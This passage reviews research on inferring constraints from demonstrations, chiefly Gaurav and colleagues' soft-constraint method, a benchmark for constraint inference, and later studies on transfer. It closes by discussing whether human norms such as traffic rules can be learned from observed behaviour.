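In all these experiments, researchers chose the constraint's inputs, so a network given only speed and gap could learn only a rule about those two quantities. On the robot tasks, the network received only the robot's position, the one quantity the true rule depends on.

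Gaurav tested how much this help matters by giving the network every state and action feature, 121 for Ant and 24 for HalfCheetah. The learned constraints no longer resembled the true rule. Behaviour also got worse on average, with the NAD rising from 2.49 to 2.95 on Ant and from 3.43 to 5.20 on HalfCheetah. Gaurav attributes this to overfitting, because a fixed number of recordings covers a higher-dimensional space more thinly. He also concludes that the network had not found a different but equally valid rule, since such a rule would have reproduced the expert's behaviour. That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the network failed to recover the true rule, because the increases in NAD are not large relative to the standard errors (0.79 for Ant and 1.70 for HalfCheetah with all features).

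To select inputs automatically, he proposes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For each feature, it compares the expert's recordings with those of an agent trained without any constraint:

D = the largest value over x of |F_expert(x) − F_agent(x)|

F(x) is the share of recorded values that are at most x. If 70% of the unconstrained agent's positions are at or below −1 and only 5% of the expert's are, D is at least 0.65. A feature with a large D is a good candidate, because the hidden rule seems to have changed the expert's values for that feature.

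One version of the procedure ranks all features in a single pass. A slower version picks the top feature, learns a constraint from it, trains a new agent under that constraint and repeats the comparison. It stops when the next feature's difference is no longer statistically significant at the 0.01 level. The slower version ranks redundant features lower. When Gaurav added an exact copy of the cart's position to the pole task, the copy's median rank was second in the single pass and fourth in the slower version.

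The feature selection method kept 2 of 3 features on the grid world, both of them correct, and 2 of 5 on the pole task, one more than necessary. On HighD it kept 7 of 16, including all five that Gaurav considered relevant, but on a simplified version of HighD it removed none of the five features. Four standard methods based on mutual information all ranked irrelevant features too high on the simplified version, though most did well on the grid world and all did well on the pole task.

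Ant was the hardest case. The procedure kept 4 of 121 features, and the relevant one was the last of the four. In five ranking runs that feature came between fifth and seventh, so stopping after four would have missed it every time. The test also looks at only one feature at a time, so it could overlook a rule about a combination, such as gap relative to speed, if neither quantity changes much on its own. The true rule for HighD is unknown, so "correct" there only means that the selection agrees with features Gaurav picked by hand.

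### A benchmark with known driving rules

A companion paper at the same conference, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), introduced a common set of tests in which even the driving tasks have a known rule, so learned constraints can be checked against it. Gaurav, Rezaee and Poupart are among the co-authors.

The benchmark has five robot tasks with limits on position. In one, the reward per step for balancing a pole is up to ten times as high on the left, but the rule forbids going too far that way. Two driving tasks use 3,041 scenarios from HighD, one with a speed limit of 40 m/s and the other with a minimum distance of 20 m. The traffic comes from real recordings, but the demonstrations come from agents that Liu and colleagues trained with the true rule, because they could not know what rule the human drivers followed. They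 discarded trajectories that broke the rule, except in tests of how violations affect learning.

The benchmark compares four methods: an adversarial one similar to GAIL-Constraint, a classifier that separates expert trajectories from generated ones, a maximum-entropy method that follows Malik et al., and a new variational method. The new method learns a probability distribution over how acceptable each action is, while the others learn a single value. The benchmark doesn't include the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues, so it doesn't show how that method would do on driving with a known rule.

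The variational method did best overall, but no method was best everywhere. On HalfCheetah, the variational method never broke the rule in testing, while the classifier broke it in 47% of trajectories and the maximum-entropy method in 40%. On the driving tasks, the rules were simple and the demonstrations never broke them, but the variational method still broke the speed limit in 24% of trajectories and the distance rule in 31%. The adversarial method had lower rates, 14% and 19%, but it often drove off the road and earned far less reward.

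Liu and colleagues also found that performance on the robot tasks fell as more demonstrations contained violations. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but even its performance dropped sharply when 80% of trajectories contained a violation. Moderate random noise in the robots' movements did little harm and sometimes led to stricter constraints and fewer violations, much as in the slippery grid world. When a driving task had both a speed and a distance rule, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

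On four 7 × 7 grid worlds, most methods learned to behave like the expert but recovered a constraint that differed clearly from the true one. The recovered constraint usually covered too many cells, even though two of the methods penalise large constraints.

Liu and colleagues chose a 20 m gap after first trying 40 m and 60 m. At the dataset's average speed of about 30 m/s, 60 m corresponds to the commonly recommended two-second gap. But agents that knew the 40 m or 60 m rule during training drove badly, often leaving the road to keep their distance. Gaurav and colleagues learned an even larger gap from HighD, 60 to 80 m at only 20 m/s. Their simulated car can't swerve off the road to keep this gap because it controls only its acceleration, but a car that could steer might do so.

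## What later research found, and whether human norms can be learned this way

The paper was given an oral slot at ICLR, which suggests it was well regarded there, but the later studies most relevant to the method tested related algorithms, not this one. Liu and colleagues give it a section in their survey under the name Inverse Soft Constraint Learning, though Gaurav and Poupart co-wrote the survey. The survey's formula for the policy step differs from the original by combining reward and penalty in one objective, and it mistakenly adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. The 2023 paper is therefore the more reliable source for implementing the method.

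Three of the later studies come from other groups, at Carnegie Mellon University and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and do not cite the paper. Gaurav, Liu and Poupart helped write a fourth. All four examine what an inferred constraint is and whether it can be used safely elsewhere.

### What goes wrong with a single task

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a learner can infer from one task. Its algorithm also alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that penalizes the learner more than the expert. Training usually makes the learner somewhat random, so it tends to go everywhere. The constraint that best separates it from the expert then forbids every place the expert did not visit, including harmless ones.

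Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty of 1. Each of the ten tasks started on the left and ended in a different cell of the right-hand column. The walls filled 36 cells of a 10 × 10 map. A constraint learned from one task covered all 36, but also covered 15 of the 64 free cells and blocked seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten constraints, each learned from a different task, did no better. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together matched the true map in every cell.

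Learning from several tasks also helps avoid costs that merely copy the reward. A cost proportional to one task's reward can reproduce the expert's behaviour on that task, but it will usually conflict with what experts do when the reward changes. Gaurav and colleagues learned from one reward function at a time, so their method lacked this check.

Identifying the true constraint exactly would take far more data. Kim and colleagues show that it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must have something to gain by breaking the rule. For a 7 × 7 grid with eight moves, that means 392 policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result. With enough tasks, a learner will be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm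 of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the episode length. The guarantee assumes that the rule and the physics are the same in every task, and because it applies only to the average, the learner may still be unsafe on individual tasks.

They also relax the requirement that experts be optimal. For a single task, they prove that the learner can earn at least as much reward as the expert while violating the true constraint hardly more often or more severely. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learner still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. Imperfect demonstrations may therefore harm the inferred constraint more than the learner's behaviour.

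### Whether the constraint needs to be separate from the reward

In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is often enough. The Lagrangian method trains an agent to maximise r − λc while adjusting λ. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling c, so λ is redundant if the algorithm can also choose c. The algorithm then only has to learn an unknown penalty c subtracted from a known reward r, which existing methods can do with one less layer of optimisation.

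The equivalence holds only if every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. The network that Gaurav and colleagues used does not meet this condition, because it caps every cost at 1.

Another difficulty with soft constraints is that a budget contains information that a penalty alone does not. In the earlier example, the short route is worth 10 and has a cost of 5, while the long route is worth 6 and has a cost of 0. Under a budget of 1, the best policy takes the short route on one trip in five. A penalty of 0.8 per unit of cost makes both routes worth 6, so an agent that only maximises the penalised reward has no reason to prefer one trip in five to any other frequency.

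Hugessen and colleagues compared their approach with the companion benchmark's version of Malik et al.'s method on the benchmark's five robot tasks, using five training runs per task. The basic version of their approach broke the rules significantly less often on three of four summary statistics. With three refinements to the training, it also earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four statistics. However, the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and results varied a lot between runs. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

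In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gaurav, Liu and Poupart, writing with Yue, Wang and colleagues, agree that learning a penalty takes less data. Their upper bound on the number of samples is smaller for penalties by a factor of (1 − γ)², ignoring other constants, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 10,000 times smaller. These are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a constraint must take that much more data, but penalties also converged faster in the experiments.

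A penalty that stops an agent from breaking a rule can fail when the environment changes, as in the survey's example of two routes. In a numerical version, a penalty of 3 keeps the agent out of a forbidden cell when the goal is worth 10. If the goal's value rises to 20 and some moves become unreliable, the forbidden route is worth 6.80 and the detour only 4.05, so the agent breaks the rule.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid worlds. They learned penalties and constraints in versions where the goal reward was 1 and 5% of moves were random, then transferred them to versions with goal rewards of 2 to 15 and 10% random moves. Agents with the transferred penalties entered forbidden cells, while agents with the transferred constraints reduced their costs to zero and approached the expert's rewards.

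Hugessen and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection. The function they learn is a multiple of the constraint, so it can serve as a constraint in the new task, with a new λ found there. In their survey, Liu and colleagues reply that extracting the constraint from a learned reward requires the right λ, and that finding it may be as hard as learning the constraint directly. This reply seems weak for hard constraints, because rescaling a prohibition does not change it. For soft constraints, the scale matters only relative to the budget, and one could set the budget to the expert's average cost under the learned function, as Kim and colleagues do for single tasks. The unsafe behaviour that Yue and colleagues report comes from reusing the learned term as a penalty, which Hugessen and colleagues do not recommend.

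### Soft constraints lose the transfer guarantee

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred cost function blocks every action that breaks the rule and would benefit the agent in both the old and the new environment. They state that this guarantee fails for soft constraints, partly because of discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, an agent can take an action with a cost of 100 if it waits 459 steps, because the discounted cost is then just under 1.

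A soft constraint still transfers better than a penalty when the reward changes, because a higher reward can outweigh a penalty but does not alter the constraint. Changes in how the environment responds, or in the expert's policy, affect both. Yue and colleagues can restore the guarantee for soft constraints if the environment responds exactly as before and policies that were optimal remain optimal, but these conditions allow little difference between the old setting and the new one. Gaurav's argument that constraints are easier to reuse than rewards is therefore best supported for hard constraints, although his method was built for soft ones.

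In the same line of work, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) defined the set of all constraints that fit an expert's behaviour in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. These constraints must assign an avoided action a higher cost than the expert's choice only if that action would have earned more reward. If breaking a rule would gain the expert nothing, the demonstrations therefore contain no evidence of the rule. For soft constraints, the definition also assumes that the expert never randomises, which excludes an expert who takes the short route on one trip in five.

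### Learning where failure becomes inevitable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found a different obstacle to transfer. Suppose an expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The expert also avoids every position and heading from which a crash is unavoidable, so the recordings look the same whether the rule is "don't hit a tree" or "don't get into a state where you will hit a tree". The learned constraint marks all of these states, not just the trees. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

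Qadri and colleagues prove that the two rules have the same optimal policies. They also prove that an idealised version of the learning algorithm, with a perfect solver and a learner that explores every state, recovers the larger set exactly. They tested a practical version by applying Kim and colleagues' algorithm to a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. They compared an agile car with one that had less than half the control over its speed and turning. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the region of inevitable failure, which they had computed separately. This region was larger for the less agile car.

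The size of the region therefore depends on the vehicle as well as on the rule. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. A careful truck driver would never be 40 m from a stationary queue at that speed, so a constraint learned from truck drivers would forbid a car from being there, although the car could still stop in time. According to Qadri and colleagues, transferring a constraint from a sluggish vehicle to an agile one makes the agile vehicle too cautious. Transfer in the other direction can work if the first vehicle is so agile that its learned constraint covers little more than the obstacle itself.

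This may partly explain the highway results, where the learned gap grew with speed, because the region where a collision is inevitable also grows with speed. However, the proof covers only hard constraints. An expert allowed limited violations may sometimes enter that region, and the recordings would then show the expert inside it.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the restrictions common to all of them. They also suggest using inputs that do not depend on the vehicle. Time to collision, for example, may transfer better than distance, though it would still not account for differences in braking.

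In his thesis, Gaurav aims only to find a constraint that explains the demonstrations. Such a constraint is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same setting, but it may not work elsewhere, because constraints that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

### What the group itself calls unsolved

Liu and colleagues list several ways to choose among constraints that fit the same demonstrations. One is to prefer the smallest constraint. Another, from a 2024 paper by Subramanian, Liu, Elmahgiubi, Rezaee and Poupart, lets the user choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The method can also indicate when there are enough demonstrations. Because it handles uncertainty by favoring stricter constraints, the agent may give up some harmless options.

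Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have tested most methods only in simulators and have hardly studied whether learned constraints carry over to real machines. They also note that most methods learn a fixed rule that cannot adapt as conditions change. Learning soft constraints from existing recordings, without letting an agent practise in the environment, also remains unsolved. Gaurav and colleagues' method needs such practice, which would be hard to arrange in a hospital or on a public road.

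### From driving gaps to human norms

The 2023 paper makes no claim about social norms. The survey mentions robots that must respect limits set by "safety, ethics, or operational requirements", and it proposes inferring constraints to align large language models with ethical guidelines. These are suggestions for future work, and the survey reports no experiments on them.

Glazier and colleagues made the connection to norms explicit in 2021. They asked whether people always follow traffic rules or break the speed limit in an emergency, and treated this as a trade-off between collective norms and personal goals. Their agent used a cognitive model of how people choose between options to combine two policies, one trained with the learned penalties and one that pursued only the original goal. They tested the agent in grid worlds, measuring path length, reward and the number of broken constraints.

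A penalty suits the emergency example because a sufficiently urgent trip can outweigh it. Yue and colleagues consider this dangerous because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Which view is right depends on the norm. Most people would accept speeding to get someone to hospital, but they would not accept a rule against torture that allowed it whenever the benefit was large enough.

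A budget handles emergencies less well. Suppose one trip in 200 is an emergency and the budget allows speeding on one trip in 100. If the reward reflects urgency, the agent will speed in emergencies first. But because it maximises reward, it will then use the rest of its budget to save time on other trips. Unlike the norm, the soft constraint limits only the amount of speeding and not the reasons for it.

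Budgets fit other norms better. For example, people tolerate a friend who is occasionally late or a neighbour who sometimes makes noise, but object when it happens too often. Even for these norms, the timing of violations can matter, because discounting makes later violations count less against the budget, while few people would consider lateness more acceptable towards the end of a friendship. Any positive budget is wrong for strict prohibitions. Setting the budget to zero removes the allowance, but the convergence proof does not cover that case.

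The method also requires researchers to specify what people want. They can plausibly do this for a highway trip, but much less so for a conversation or a family dinner. If a researcher assumes that diners want only to save money, tipping will look like obedience to a rule, although some diners may be generous. When the specified goal is wrong, the algorithm can treat any preference missing from it as a norm. It also can't detect norms that nobody is tempted to break, because those norms don't change behaviour.

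The method also assumes that the demonstrators comply. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h and most drivers do 110. The algorithm has to keep the recorded drivers within the budget, so it will lower the cost of driving at 110 until they fit. It learns what drivers do, even if the same drivers would say that everyone should slow down. Kim and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect experts does not solve this, because it ensures only that the learner will be about as safe as the people it learned from. Recordings of behaviour alone cannot show where common behaviour differs from what people approve of.

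People also follow different norms. Qiao, Liu, Poupart and Xu addressed part of this problem in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023), which Liu and colleagues include in their survey. The method separates mixed recordings by type of demonstrator and infers a constraint for each type. It could learn separate rules for cautious and assertive drivers instead of an average that neither group follows. But habitual speeders would then appear as a group with a looser rule, and someone would still have to decide which group to imitate. Norms such as merging in turn are a further complication, because one driver's compliance depends on what the others do. The survey lists competition between drivers in heavy traffic as an open problem.

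Finally, researchers choose what the constraint can depend on. The highway constraint used only speed and distance, so it could not represent an exception for an ambulance or a stricter rule in rain. Many norms depend on consent, promises or someone's role, which sensors do not record directly. Supplying every available input is not an easy fix, because extra inputs made the learned rule worse in the robot experiments.

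In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite work on language models that learns a cost function from people's preferences and then limits that cost during training. They suggest inferring the constraint from observed data instead, so that people wouldn't have to compare answers. But this would lose people's judgements about which answer is more acceptable, because a sample of ordinary text shows only that somebody wrote it.
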